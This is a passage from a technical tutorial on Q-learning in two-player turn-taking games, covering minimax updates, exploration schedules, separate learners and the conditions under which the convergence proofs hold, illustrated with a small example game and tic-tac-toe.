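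In the example game, the pass sets a = 3, b = 5, c = 0 and d = 10, then L = min(3, 5) = 3 and R = min(0, 10) = 0. This is backward induction with the results stored under moves instead of states. For tic-tac-toe, the pass takes 16,167 updates, one for each entry. Littman points out that a *topological sort*, a standard procedure for listing items so that each comes after everything it depends on, gives a suitable order. The program therefore does not have to measure how far each position is from the end.

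The order of the updates affects the amount of work but not the result. The height of a move is the largest number of plies from that move to the end of the game, counting the move itself. A move of height 1 ends the game, so its entry is exact after one sweep, in which the program updates every entry once. Suppose that after k sweeps all entries of height k or less are exact. A move of height k + 1 leads to a position where every move has height k or less, so its target in the next sweep is exact, regardless of when in the sweep the update happens. Exact entries stay exact because another update computes the same number. A game of at most h plies is therefore solved after at most h sweeps, the same bound that Boige and colleagues give for exact value iteration.

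The example game reaches this bound if the program updates Max's moves first. In the first sweep, L and R have targets of 0 because the entries for the replies are still 0, and then the replies get their exact values. The second sweep sets L to 3 and leaves R at 0. For tic-tac-toe, nine sweeps, or 145,503 updates, are always enough. Any stretch of play in which the program updates every entry at least once, in any order, does at least as much as one sweep.

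Replaying a single game backwards is more limited. In a notebook on programming Q-learning, Verhoeven describes this method as common in tic-tac-toe programs. If the first game is L followed by a, the replay sets a to 3 and then L to min(3, 0) = 0, because the program has not tried b and its entry is still 0. The replay is exact for the entries it uses, but it can't supply the value of a reply that nobody has played.

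If positions can recur, there may be no last move to start from, but repeated sweeps still converge to the true values when the discount γ is below 1. Let E be the largest error in the table. Each entry for s′ is within E of its true value, so the largest and smallest entries are within E of the true maximum and minimum. The target multiplies the maximum or minimum by γ, so after one sweep every entry is within γE of its true value. With γ = 0.9 and a starting error of 1, 44 sweeps bring every entry to within 0.01. The argument gives no such guarantee when γ = 1.

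Setting α = 1 does not work in games with dice. If a die roll decides whether a move leads to a state worth 6 or one worth 0, each update replaces the entry with the latest outcome, so the entry keeps jumping between 6 and 0 instead of converging to the average.

### A maximum in the wrong place

The most common mistake in programming Q-learning for games is to keep Watkins's maximum when the next state belongs to the opponent. This amounts to assuming that Min will make whichever move is best for Max. In the example game, L gets the value max(3, 5) = 5 and R gets max(0, 10) = 10. Max therefore chooses R, a competent Min answers with c, and Max receives 0 instead of the 3 that L guarantees.

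A wrong sign in the negamax version leads to the same choice. The table below shows the values that L and R approach under four targets, once the entries for Min's replies are correct.

| Target for Max's move | L | R | Max's choice | Payoff if Min replies well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest payoff to Max (correct) | 3 | 0 | L | 3 |
| Largest payoff to Max | 5 | 10 | R | 0 |
| Largest payoff to Min, without the minus sign | −3 | 0 | R | 0 |
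| Minus the smallest payoff to Min | 5 | 10 | R | 0 |

The third row has the correct replies for Min (a after L and c after R) but counts Min's payoff as Max's. The fourth row shows what would result from copying the minimum in Littman's self-play formula as printed.

The table entries converge under all four targets, so convergence is no evidence that the program is correct. Training games may not expose the fault either. If the program plays both sides and makes each player choose the highest payoff to Max, Min will answer R with d, Max will collect 10, and the results will match the table. The fault is easier to see in a game with a known value. In tic-tac-toe, all nine opening moves have a true value of 0, but with γ = 1 and a maximum on both players' turns, their entries approach 1 for X, because X can win from any opening if O cooperates.

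A maximum is correct if s′ is the program's own next turn, as it is when the program treats the opponent as part of the environment. The textbook chapter *multi agent reinforcement learning* describes such a loop, in which the program waits for the other players and adds up the payoffs that arrive in the meantime. The code looks almost identical to that of the ply-by-ply loop, and the mistake comes from combining the waiting loop's maximum with the ply-by-ply loop's next state. The two loops also learn different things. Littman shows that the waiting loop learns the best policy against the opponent it meets, if that opponent's policy is fixed, rather than the minimax policy.

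### One scheme for many kinds of decision

The ply-by-ply update resembles ordinary Q-learning so closely that one theory can cover both. Littman and Szepesvári write the value of a state as

V(s) = ⊗ₐ [ R(s,a) + γ · ⊕ₛ′ V(s′) ],

with two operators left open. The first, ⊗, summarises the values of the available moves in a single number. The second, ⊕, does the same for the states that can follow a given move. Choosing the two operators specifies what kind of problem the equation describes.

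| Setting | Summary of the moves (⊗) | Summary of the next states (⊕) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision problem | largest value | average weighted by probability |
| Turn-taking game | largest on Max's turn, smallest on Min's | average weighted by probability |
| Judging a fixed policy | average weighted by the policy's probabilities | average weighted by probability |
| Forced exploration | largest average that a permitted policy can reach | average weighted by probability |

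An ordinary decision problem is a turn-taking game in which Min never moves. In the last row, the learner must choose among policies that keep exploring, for instance by making a random move 5 per cent of the time. If a state has two moves worth 4 and 1, and a random move is equally likely to be either, the best such policy is worth 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 2.5 = 3.925. A different ⊗ covers games where both players move at once, and a minimum for ⊕ covers players who plan for the worst possible outcome of chance.

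When ⊕ is the ordinary weighted average, a single learning rule serves every choice of ⊗ that does not itself depend on the unknown payoffs and probabilities:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s,a) + α · [ r + γ · ⊗ Q(s′,a′) ].

The rule does not contain ⊕ because sampling estimates the average. In a program, only the function that summarises the next state's entries has to change.

Littman and Szepesvári require both operators to be *non-expansions*. For ⊗, this means that if each move's value changes by at most some amount, the summary also changes by at most that amount. This property is why, in the argument about repeated sweeps, errors of at most E in the entries led to an error of at most E in their maximum or minimum. When γ is below 1, the property ensures that the equation has exactly one solution. It is also a condition of Littman and Szepesvári's general convergence theorem for the learning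 rule.

The maximum, minimum, mean and median are all non-expansions. The mode, or most frequent value, isn't. The numbers 0, 0, 10 and 10.1 have a mode of 0, while 0, 0.1, 10 and 10 have a mode of 10, although no number has changed by more than 0.1. The *Boltzmann-weighted average* isn't a non-expansion either. It weights each value x in proportion to eˣ, or a similar exponential, so that better moves count for more. For two moves worth 0 and 2, it gives about 1.762. Raising the 2 by 0.1 raises the average by more than that, about 0.109, to about 1.871. A programmer who replaces the maximum with this smoother average loses the guarantee of a single solution.

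The misplaced maximum, by contrast, passes the test because it is the correct operator for a problem in which one player controls both sides. The learning rule finds the values of that problem.

If Min follows a fixed policy, we can replace the minimum on Min's turn with an average weighted by the probabilities of Min's replies. This average is also a non-expansion.

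## Values against a particular opponent and values against the best opponent

Values averaged over Min's replies depend on which policy Min follows. The *best-response value* of a state is the highest expected payoff Max can get from it against a particular Min policy. Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis (2026), in *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives*, call any policy that achieves this maximum a *best response*. The minimax value is the highest expected payoff Max can get when Min plays as well as possible.

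Write B(s) for the best-response value of state s. It follows the same recursion as V(s), with the weighted average over Min's replies in place of the minimum. In a game without dice or discounting that pays only at the end, the best-response value of a move is that of the state it leads to. In the example game, L and R have these values against three different Mins:

| Min's policy | L | R | Max's best choice |
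|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful (b after L, d after R) | 5 | 10 | R |
| Random (a coin flip each time) | 4 | 5 | R |
| Perfect (a after L, c after R) | 3 | 0 | L |

Plain Q-learning updates only on Max's turns and treats Min as part of the environment. It learns the values in the row for the Min it trains against if Min's policy stays fixed and the program meets the usual conditions on exploration and step sizes.

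### How the two values compare

The best-response value is never below the minimax value. Max has a policy that secures at least V(s) against every policy of Min's, including the one Min is using. Max's best response to that policy does at least as well, so B(s) ≥ V(s). The same holds for each move, since a move is worth as much as the state it leads to. Once plain Q-learning has converged, the values in its table can therefore be higher than the minimax values but never lower.

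The two values are equal if Min plays perfectly in every state that can arise from s, including states that arise only after a mistake by Max. The proof is by induction on height. At the end of the game, both values are Max's payoff. On Max's turn, every next state can arise, so B and V are equal on all of them by the induction hypothesis, and their maximums are equal. On Min's turn, Min moves only to states with the lowest V. B and V are equal on those states, so the average of B over them is that lowest value, which is V(s).

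The Q-table can differ from the minimax values even when Min holds Max to the minimax value of the opening. Suppose Min always answers L with a, but answers R with d 20 per cent of the time. R is then worth 2, which is less than the 3 Max gets from L, so Max still can't get more than 3. The opening has the right value, but the entry for R is 2 instead of 0. Min could answer R with d up to 30 per cent of the time without giving Max more than 3.

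### A perfect but predictable opponent

If Min plays perfectly but always picks the same move in a given position, some positions will never come up, and the program can't learn their values however long it trains.

Probably wrong's *Computers learning Tic-Tac-Toe Pt. 1* (2025), a tutorial on a programming blog, describes training a Q-learning program as second player against a minimax player that always chose the same move when several were equally good. The learned values matched the minimax values fairly well in the positions that came up, but the program visited far fewer positions than against a random opponent.

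A program that plays O may have to move in any of 2,097 positions. If X's moves never vary, O faces at most 249 of them, with one at its first turn, at most 8 at its second, 8 × 6 = 48 at its third and 8 × 6 × 4 = 192 at its fourth. If X always opens in the centre, the program learns nothing about games that open in a corner. The table entries for those games keep their starting values, so an opponent who opens in a corner may beat the program even while playing badly.

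Anderson and colleagues explain why incomplete exploration is a greater problem with two players than with one. A lone decision-maker can stop training once the table is accurate for every position its own policy reaches. The policy may not be optimal, but its value in the table is correct. In a game, the opponent can move outside the explored positions, where the payoff may be much worse than the table indicates. If Min always plays b after L during training, plain Q-learning gives L a value of 5, but an opponent who plays a will hold Max to 3.

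### An opponent that explores

Random moves by the opponent would fill these gaps, but they also change the values that plain Q-learning learns. Suppose Min explores at rate ε, making a random move with probability ε and the perfect move otherwise. A random reply to L pays 4 on average and a random reply to R pays 5, so

- L is worth (1 − ε) · 3 + ε · 4 = 3 + ε;
- R is worth (1 − ε) · 0 + ε · 5 = 5ε.

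The two values are equal when 3 + ε = 5ε, or ε = 0.75. Above that rate, the program prefers R. The last two columns of the table show the limits of the ply-by-ply update.

| Min's exploration rate | L, plain Q-learning | R, plain Q-learning | L, ply by ply | R, ply by ply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

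The ply-by-ply limits are the same at every exploration rate, but more exploration can speed up learning because the rarer replies come up sooner.

The effect of a small exploration rate can add up over a longer game. If Min makes at most k moves, the probability that none of them is random is at least (1 − ε)^k, and when none is random, Max averages no more than the minimax value. In tic-tac-toe, O makes at most four moves, so at ε = 0.1 O plays them all perfectly with probability at least 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. X can therefore win at most about 34 per cent of games, and plain Q-learning's entries for X's opening moves can be at most about 0.34, compared with a minimax value of 0.

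When a program uses plain Q-learning to train against a copy of itself that also explores, the values in its table are for play against an opponent that makes random mistakes, even if the copy otherwise plays perfectly.

### Exploration that fades

One remedy is to reduce the exploration rate over time, but not so fast that the players stop trying some moves. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, call a way of choosing moves *greedy in the limit with infinite exploration*, or GLIE, if it meets two conditions:

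- in every state that the program visits infinitely often, it makes every move infinitely often;
- the probability of a move that does not have the highest entry falls to 0.

An exploration rate of c/n, where n is the number of visits to the state and c is a constant between 0 and 1, meets both conditions. The rate falls to 0, so random moves become rare, but they never stop completely because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit. With c = 0.9, a state gets about 7 random moves in its first 1,000 visits and about 13 in its first million. A rate of 1/n² would fall too fast, because the expected number of random moves over all visits would be only about 1.64.

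Singh and colleagues' main theorem is about SARSA, whose target uses the move the program actually makes next. They prove that with GLIE exploration, SARSA's table converges to the optimal values Q\* and the program's play converges to an optimal policy. Q-learning with GLIE exploration gives the same two results. Earlier theorems about Q-learning covered only the table's convergence, so they applied even to a program that kept playing at random for ever. The SARSA theorem assumes a single decision-maker in a fixed environment, a discount factor below 1, suitable step sizes and a way to get from every state to every other.

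Singh and colleagues also consider programs whose exploration does not fade because they choose the highest-ranked move with one fixed probability, the second-ranked with another, and so on. SARSA then finds the best policy among those that explore in this way, which may not be the best policy overall. Their example has three states, two moves and γ = 0.9. Without exploration, the better move in one state has a value of 75.8 and the other 74.9. If half of all moves are exploratory, the values become 58.6 and 58.8, reversing the order, because the first move leads to a state where a random choice can greatly reduce the return.

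The proof extends to two players who take turns. Suppose a program plays both sides and uses SARSA after every ply, so that the target for L is the entry for Min's actual reply. With a constant exploration rate, the entries approach 3 + ε and 5ε, as in plain Q-learning against an exploring Min. If both players' exploration rates fall to 0, so does the average gap between the entry for Min's actual reply and the smallest entry. In the proof, a gap of this kind is a disturbance that shrinks to 0, and the rest of the argument relies on the maximum being a non-expansion. The minimum is also a non-expansion, so in a discounted game the entries converge to the minimax values.

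Singh and colleagues point out that as a program explores less, it also adapts more slowly, which is a disadvantage if the opponent later changes its policy.

### Two learners with separate tables

The ply-by-ply update needs one program that processes every move and treats one player's gain as the other's loss. Two separate programs can each keep a table for their own moves and treat the other as part of the environment. Neither faces a fixed opponent, because both change their policies as they learn. Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) identify this changing environment as the main difficulty for separate learners in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*.

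In the example game, suppose all entries start at 0, both programs use α = 0.5, and Max first plays R. If Min answers with d, Max's entry for R rises to 5 and Min's entry for d falls to −5, so Min now prefers c. If Max keeps playing R, the payoff is 0 each time and Max's entry for R falls to 2.5, then 1.25, and so on. Max's first estimate was reasonable given how Min was playing then, but Min's play has since changed.

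Learning still settles in this game because Min moves last. Each of Min's replies has a fixed payoff, so Min's entries approach −3, −5, 0 and −10 whatever Max does, provided Min keeps trying every reply. Once Min's entries are in the right order, Min's policy stops changing and Max faces a fixed opponent.

The same argument applies to any finite turn-taking game in which both programs keep exploring at a constant rate, no two moves tie for best in the limit, and the step sizes are suitable. The choices at the last ply settle first. This fixes the environment for the ply before, so its choices settle next, and so on back to the opening.

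The resulting values are best-response values, so they still depend on ε. With ε = 0.2, Max's entry for L approaches 3.2, while Min's best entry after L approaches −3. The two tables give different values for the same position because each player's table reflects the opponent's random moves but not the player's own.

### Jehiel and Samet's theorems

Jehiel and Samet (2000), in *Learning to Play Games in Extensive Form by Valuation*, prove several results about separate learners that use a simpler rule than Q-learning. The games are finite, and the players take turns and see the whole position. Each player keeps a number for each of its own moves and usually makes the move with the highest number. After each game, the player updates the numbers for all the moves it made, using a form of payoff averaging based only on the final payoff. The player doesn't need to know the other players' payoffs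 or even how many players there are.

Suppose the learner's payoff is always 1 for a win or 0 for a loss, and the learner has a policy that forces a win. It keeps a number for each move, always picks a move with the highest number, and breaks ties at random. After each game, it replaces the number for each move it made with that game's payoff. If no starting number is negative, then with probability 1 the learner wins every game from some point on, whatever the other players do.

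To see why, consider a game in which L wins or loses depending on the opponent's reply, and R always wins. Both numbers start at 0. If the learner tries R, R's number becomes 1 and stays there, so the learner plays R from then on. If the learner tries L and wins, it keeps playing L until the opponent makes the reply that beats it, which returns L's number to 0. The two moves are then tied again, and the learner has another chance of one half to pick R, so with probability 1 the losses eventually stop. If the opponent never finds the reply that beats L, the learner may play L indefinitely, winning every game without having found the policy that guarantees a win.

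The theorem applies to the first player in Connect Four if a draw counts as a loss, because that player can force a win. It also applies to either player in tic-tac-toe if a draw counts as a win, because both can avoid losing. The theorem gives no limit on how long learning takes.

With three or more payoffs, this rule can fail even when the learner is alone. Suppose R gives a payoff of 2, and L leads to a second choice between 10 and −10. A learner that tries L and then picks −10 records −10 for L. When it first tries R, it records 2 for R, and it never returns to L.

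Exploration alone does not solve this. Jehiel and Samet show that even if the learner has the correct values for the second choice, an occasional random move there resets the value of L to −10, and only another random move brings the learner back to L. The learner ends up getting 10 about half the time and 2 the other half, however small the exploration rate.

Averaging solves the problem. For each move, the learner now records the average payoff of all the games in which it made that move, and it makes a random move with a small constant probability. For any chosen margin, if this probability is small enough, the learner's long-run average payoff is, with probability 1, at most that margin below the *maxmin payoff*, which is the most the learner can guarantee. In a zero-sum game, the maxmin payoff is the minimax value.

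The theorem assumes nothing about the other players, who may change their policies to reduce the learner's payoff. It therefore can't guarantee the learner more than the maxmin payoff, although the learner may do better against weak opponents.

The last theorem applies when all players learn using averaging and constant exploration, and the game has exactly one *subgame-perfect equilibrium*. This is a set of policies in which no player could gain by changing only its own policy, starting from any position, including those that normal play would never reach. In a zero-sum game, both players in this equilibrium choose a move with the best minimax value in every state.

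Jehiel and Samet prove that if the exploration rate is small enough, then with probability 1 there is a time after which all players choose the equilibrium move in every position, except when they move at random. Their proof uses the backward argument described above for Max and Min. In the example game, the averages for L and R approach 3 + ε and 5ε, so the exploration rate ε must be below 0.75.

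Requiring a single equilibrium excludes tic-tac-toe, where all nine opening moves have the same minimax value. *Reinforcement Learning in Perfect-Information Games* (Pak, 2006) gives a version that allows such ties. It requires that if one player gets the same payoff from two outcomes, so does every other player. Every two-player zero-sum game meets this condition, since one player's payoff determines the other's.

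Pak also objects to a constant exploration rate, because a player should experiment less in its millionth game than in its first few. In Pak's model, players always choose the move that looks best, but their estimates contain random errors that shrink with experience. In one example, the estimate is the move's average past payoff plus a random error divided by the number of times the player has made that move. In another, the player recalls the payoff from one past game at random, with a small and shrinking chance of recalling a meaningless number instead.

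In both cases, the probability that a game follows an equilibrium path approaches 1. Mistakes become rare but never stop, because every move still occurs infinitely often.

### Separate learners in endless games

A game that need not end may have no last decision from which learning can start to settle. Two desirable properties of a learner are usually called *rationality* and *convergence*. A rational learner finds a best response to an opponent whose policy settles down, and a convergent one reaches an equilibrium when all players use the same method. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies separate Q-learners as rational but not convergent in general.

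Sayin and colleagues obtain both properties in discounted zero-sum games with a modified method, in which each player keeps an estimated value for every state as well as a table for its own moves, and updates the state values more slowly than the table. Each player can then respond to the other's current policy while the estimated values of later states stay nearly constant. Their theorem also covers games with simultaneous moves. A turn-taking game is the special case where, in each state, one player has only one option.

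Much of the evidence on unmodified Q-learning with separate tables comes from simulations of firms setting prices. In these simulations, two tables can settle on outcomes that depend on the details of the setup. The games are not zero-sum, because both firms can gain from high prices, so the results can't show what would happen in an endless zero-sum game.

Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two firms that take turns choosing a price. Customers buy from the cheaper firm and split evenly if the prices are equal. Prices run from 0 to 1, and the firms earn the most together when both charge 0.5. With only a few possible prices, the firms often settled on high prices, and each had learned to punish the other for undercutting. With more possible prices, they more often fell into cycles in which prices drifted down and then jumped back up. These cycles kept average prices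 above the competitive level but were generally not equilibria, so at least one firm could have gained by changing its policy.

Siegieda, at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, repeated simulations in Klein's framework and grouped the final prices. The runs ended in a range of patterns that average prices and profits had hidden. Kephart and Tesauro (2000), in *Pseudo-Convergent Q-Learning by Competitive Pricebots*, report a related result in which two pricing programs nearly settle, but a small gap between the Q-table entries and their expected targets never closes. They found no equivalent in Q-learning with a single learner.

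Separate learners can also fail because one of them withholds information. Asadi and colleagues study games in which Max tries to reach a target and Min tries to prevent it. Suppose Min moves first and one of its moves leads straight to the target. If Min always makes that move, it loses every training game, but Max never sees the rest of the game and can't learn to play it.

Asadi and colleagues therefore assume that both players want to learn during training. They give each player a separate algorithm, and the two algorithms find nearly optimal policies with high probability without communicating. The number of steps grows only polynomially with the size of the game, the required accuracy and a measure of how long it takes to reach the target. The players must know this measure in advance. The algorithms learn good moves at the last step first and work backwards, so they impose the order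 in which choices settle in a finite game.

### Exploiting weak opponents or playing safe

A player scores the most against a known opponent by following best-response values. Against the random Min, R yields 5 on average and L yields 4, so a player who follows the minimax values scores 1 less per game on average. In tic-tac-toe, the program in "Probably wrong" learned to beat a random opponent more often than a minimax player does, but it occasionally lost.

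Minimax values also don't reflect how likely the opponent is to make a mistake or how much the player would gain from it. Suppose d were worth 1,000 instead of 10, and Max believed that Min would play randomly with probability p and perfectly otherwise. L would be worth 3 + p and R would be worth 500p, so R would be better if p were above about 0.6 per cent. Few people would play L in that game unless they were almost certain that their opponent was perfect.

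With the original payoff of 10, though, R is the better choice only if p is above 75 per cent. A player who learned to prefer R from a weak opponent would give up 3 per game against a strong one. A best response also depends on the opponent not changing, and learning it takes many games against that opponent. The minimax policy requires neither, so it is the safer choice against strangers, strong players and opponents who adapt.

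When several moves tie for the best minimax value, Max can exploit an opponent's mistakes without giving up the guarantee by choosing the tied move with the highest best-response value. Tic-tac-toe has many such ties, and some of its opening moves give a weak opponent more chances to make mistakes than others do. A program could consider only the moves with the best minimax value and use plain Q-learning to choose between them. It would never fall below the minimax value, but it would need to know the minimax values first. This doesn't help in the example game, because L is the only move with the best minimax value.

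Anderson and colleagues offer another compromise for games too large to explore fully, which is to guarantee a payoff against a chosen set of opponents. The program uses ply-by-ply updates and plays its current best policy against itself and each opponent in the set. It stops when no new positions appear and the table no longer changes. The resulting policy is guaranteed to earn at least the table's value against every opponent in the set, but not against other opponents.

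They tested this method on Atlatl, a war game between a red and a blue side, in a scenario with about a billion states. When the program trained without the 16 hand-written policies they chose as opponents, its red side earned less than the table's value against some of them. When it trained with them, both sides earned at least the table's value against all 16, and training took about 500,000 games, or roughly 20 minutes on a laptop processor. In longer runs of 2 and 4 million games that added random exploration, policies trained with the 16 opponents tended to be more cautious than those trained without them. The researchers attribute this partly to training time spent on the 16 opponents instead of on wider exploration.

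## What the convergence proof assumes, and what fails without each assumption

A Q-table converges to the right values only under certain conditions on the game, the step sizes and the moves the program tries. The first proofs covered a single decision-maker, and later ones extended the result to two players who take turns.

### The theorem

Watkins and Dayan proved their 1992 theorem for one decision-maker with finitely many states and moves, bounded payoffs and a discount factor γ below 1. Write α₁, α₂, α₃ and so on for the step sizes that the program uses in successive updates of one entry. Suppose that, for every entry in the table,

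- the sum α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … is infinite;
- the sum of the squares, α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + …, is finite.

Then, with probability 1, every entry converges to its true value Q\*(s,a). The step size 1/n meets both conditions.

Their proof turns the program's record into a card game. The program writes each update on a card, with the state, the move, the payoff, the next state and the step size α, and puts the card on top of a deck. The bottom card holds the starting entries. To make move a in state s, a player discards cards from the top until one matches s and a, then flips a coin that comes up heads with probability equal to that card's α. On heads, the player receives the card's payoff and moves to its next state, keeping only the cards below. On tails, the player discards the card and keeps searching. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the starting entry for s and a, and the game stops.

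The best expected payoff in this card game equals the current table entry. The newest matching card is used with probability α. Otherwise, the player faces the deck without that card, where the best expected payoff is the old entry. With a constant α, these probabilities are the weights of the running average described earlier. As the deck grows, the payoffs and transition frequencies in the card game approach those of the real game, so the table approaches Q\*. Regehr and Ayoub (2021) give the full argument in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, using only one outside result about averages.

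Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, points out a gap in the original proof, which implicitly assumes that the choice of entry to update does not depend on earlier results. A program that usually plays the move with the highest entry violates this assumption, but Tsitsiklis's own proof allows such programs. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) verifies convergence in the proof-checking language Lean, including for a program that learns from one continuous run of moves.

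### Why the errors shrink

Tsitsiklis's proof has two parts, one about averaging and one about the exact backup. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, 1993) presents a similar proof developed at about the same time.

Write (TQ)(s,a) for the number that the exact backup would assign to a move, given the current table. The learning update is then

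Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s,a) + α · [ (TQ)(s,a) + w ],

where w is the difference between the observed target and its average. If a die roll leads to a state worth 6 or one worth 0 with equal probability, and γ = 1, the exact backup gives 3 and w is either 3 or −3. Its average is 0. Under the two step-size conditions, the accumulated effect of w on an entry goes to 0, so each entry follows the exact backup.

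The exact backup reduces errors. If every entry is within D of its true value, every exact target is within γD of that value. After enough updates, the entry's old error has faded, the accumulated noise is small, and the targets contribute an error of at most γD. With γ = 0.9, every error is eventually below, say, 0.95D. The same argument then applies with 0.95D in place of D, and after 90 such rounds the bound is below 1 per cent of the original D. The proof shows that each round ends, but it doesn't limit how long a round takes.

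The argument needs some initial bound D. If every payoff is between −10 and 10 and γ = 0.9, entries that start between −100 and 100 stay there, because no target can exceed 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100 in size.

Both proofs had to extend the existing theory of averaging. Tsitsiklis explains that the standard method tracked a smooth measure of error, such as the square root of the sum of squared errors. But with discounting, the exact backup is guaranteed to shrink only the *largest* error.

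### From one player to two

The averaging argument and the bound γD still hold when the update uses a minimum in Min's states. Littman and Szepesvári prove, as a case of a more general theorem, that the ply-by-ply table converges to the minimax action values with probability 1 if γ is below 1 and the step sizes meet the same conditions.

Their theorem reduces the problem to a simpler one, in which the next states' entries are already correct and never change. If averaging finds the right values in that simpler problem, it also finds them when all the entries are changing, provided that errors in other entries have a limited effect. In Q-learning, an update reduces the weight of the old entry by α, while an error of E in the next state's entries changes the result by at most αγE. Since γ is below 1, each update removes more old error than it can add. The journal version, *A Unified Analysis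 of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Szepesvári and Littman, 1999), applies the same approach to several other learning methods.

### A shorter proof for games that must end

If a game must end within a fixed number of plies, an easier proof works even with γ = 1. It uses induction on the height of a move, starting from the last ply.

A move of height 1 ends the game. Its entry is a weighted average of payoffs that all have the same expected value. The Robbins–Monro theorem, the outside result that Regehr and Ayoub use, implies that this average converges to that value under the two step-size conditions.

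Now suppose that all entries of height k or less converge to their true values. A move of height k + 1 leads to a state where every move has height k or less, so the largest or smallest entry in that state converges too. The target for the move is therefore a sample with the right expected value, plus an error that shrinks to 0. The samples average to the true value and the errors average to 0, so the entry converges. This argument covers tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and any dice game with a limit on its length.

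Anderson and colleagues cover the case without dice at γ = 1, where a step size of 1 makes the table exact after a finite number of updates. They show that the starting entries don't matter except in states that can recur. This exception matters for programs that represent the end of the game as a state that repeats forever with a payoff of 0. The entry for that state must start at 0, because every update copies its old value back into it. If it started at 5 in the example game, L would come out at 8 instead of 3, and R at 5 instead of 0.

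### Updating every entry for ever

Watkins and Dayan call this the most important condition. An entry that the program never updates keeps its starting value, and the entries for earlier moves may depend on it.

In the five plays of the example game, the entry for L stayed at 0 until Min had tried both replies, and it would stay there forever if Min never tried b. If Min never tried d instead, the entry for R would converge to min(0, 0) = 0, which happens to be correct. If the entry for d started at −5, the entry for R would converge to −5.

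High starting values cause the opposite problem. If all entries start at 20 and Min never tries c, the entry for R converges to min(20, 10) = 10. Max then prefers R, and an opponent who knows about c holds Max to 0.

The proof assumes that each entry is updated infinitely often. If a move's reward is 0 or 10 on a coin flip, four tries all give 10 with probability 1/16, and any fixed number of tries leaves some chance of a large error. Watkins and Dayan note that, when outcomes are random, no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker condition. An entry also needs further updates after the entries for later moves have improved.

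The program can update entries in any order, and some more often than others. It can start from any position, make one move, update the entry and jump to an unrelated position.

If both players explore at a constant rate in tic-tac-toe, every legal sequence of moves has a positive probability in every game, so the program updates every entry infinitely often with probability 1. But with an exploration rate of 0.1, a particular nine-move game in which the players choose every move only because they are exploring has a probability of just 0.1⁹/9!, or about 3 in 10¹⁵.

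### Steps that add up to infinity

When the target is fixed, an update with step size α leaves a fraction 1 − α of the old error. If the step sizes shrink too quickly, some of the initial error remains forever.

For example, let the nth step size be 1/(n + 1)². The fraction of the starting error that remains in the limit is

(1 − 1/4) · (1 − 1/9) · (1 − 1/16) · … = 1/2.

Each factor 1 − 1/k² equals (k − 1)(k + 1)/k², so most of the terms in the product cancel. The fraction left after N updates is (N + 2)/(2N + 2), which is 0.545 after ten updates and never falls below 0.5. If the entry for a starts at 0 and every payoff is 3, the entry approaches 1.5.

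The loss compounds at earlier plies. In a line of forced moves that ends with a reward of 1, with all entries starting at 0, the last move's entry approaches 1/2. The entry before it can't exceed 1/4, because it moves only half of the way to a target that is at most 1/2. In a line of nine plies, the first entry can't exceed 1/512.

Each entry's step sizes must have an infinite sum. A program that bases its step size on the total number of moves can violate this condition. Suppose it uses 1/t on its tth move overall, and one entry gets updates only on moves 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The entry gets infinitely many updates, but its step sizes are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, which add up to 2. The weight on the first target then never falls below about 29 per cent, even though that target was calculated from the arbitrary starting entries. Chang and Bansal avoid this by keeping a separate count of updates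 for each entry.

Regehr and Ayoub point out that this condition already implies infinitely many updates, since a finite number of steps of size 1 or less has a finite sum.

### Steps whose squares have a finite sum

Large steps erase the starting error quickly, but they also keep adding noise. If a move's payoffs have variance σ² and the step size is constant, each update turns an entry's variance v into (1 − α)²v + α²σ². The variance stops changing when

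v = ασ²/(2 − α).

A payoff that is 0 or 10 with equal probability has variance 25. With α fixed at 0.5, the entry's variance converges to 25/3, so its standard deviation stays at about 2.9 however long training lasts.

This can affect the choice of move. Suppose Min always answers L with move a but flips a coin after R. L is then worth 3 and R is worth 5, so plain Q-learning should rank R higher. With α = 0.5, noise in the entry for R makes the program rank L higher about 30 per cent of the time.

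In a ply-by-ply table, the noise also causes a systematic error. If Min has two replies, each with a payoff to Max of 0 or 10 with equal probability, both are worth 5. But with α = 0.5, the smaller of the two fluctuating entries averages about 3.3, so the entry for Max's previous move is too low on average.

Smaller constant steps reduce both problems. *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2026) proves that, for a discounted problem, training long enough with a small enough constant step size brings every entry within any chosen error with high probability. The step size in the theorem is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so halving the error requires steps about a quarter as large. The variance formula gives the same relationship for a single average.

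The condition on the squares is sufficient but not necessary for a single average. With step size 1/√n, the squares are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum is infinite. The variance of the average still falls to 0 because the step sizes do.

Learning can still be slow when both conditions are met. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* estimated two state values, 5.34 and 4.31, from 20,000 sampled transitions. A constant step size of 0.05 left an error of about 0.17. Of two step sizes that meet both conditions, 1/n left an error of 1.71 and 1/n^0.7 left an error of 0.045. The first 20,000 step sizes add up to about 10 for 1/n and about 62 for 1/n^0.7.

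The ply-by-ply update does not need this condition in a finite game without chance events. Each move has one payoff and one next state, so σ² is 0 and there is no noise to average out. With a constant α of 0.5, the error in the entry for a move that ends the game halves with each update. Once the entries for later moves are accurate, the errors in the entries before them also halve with each update, so the induction on height still works.

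Even in a game without dice, plain Q-learning's targets vary if the opponent's replies vary, and a constant step size then leaves noise in the table.

### Discounting, or play that must end

Consider a single player in a state with two moves. "Stop" pays 1 and ends the game. "Wait" pays 0 and returns to the same state. With a discount factor of γ, a correct table must satisfy

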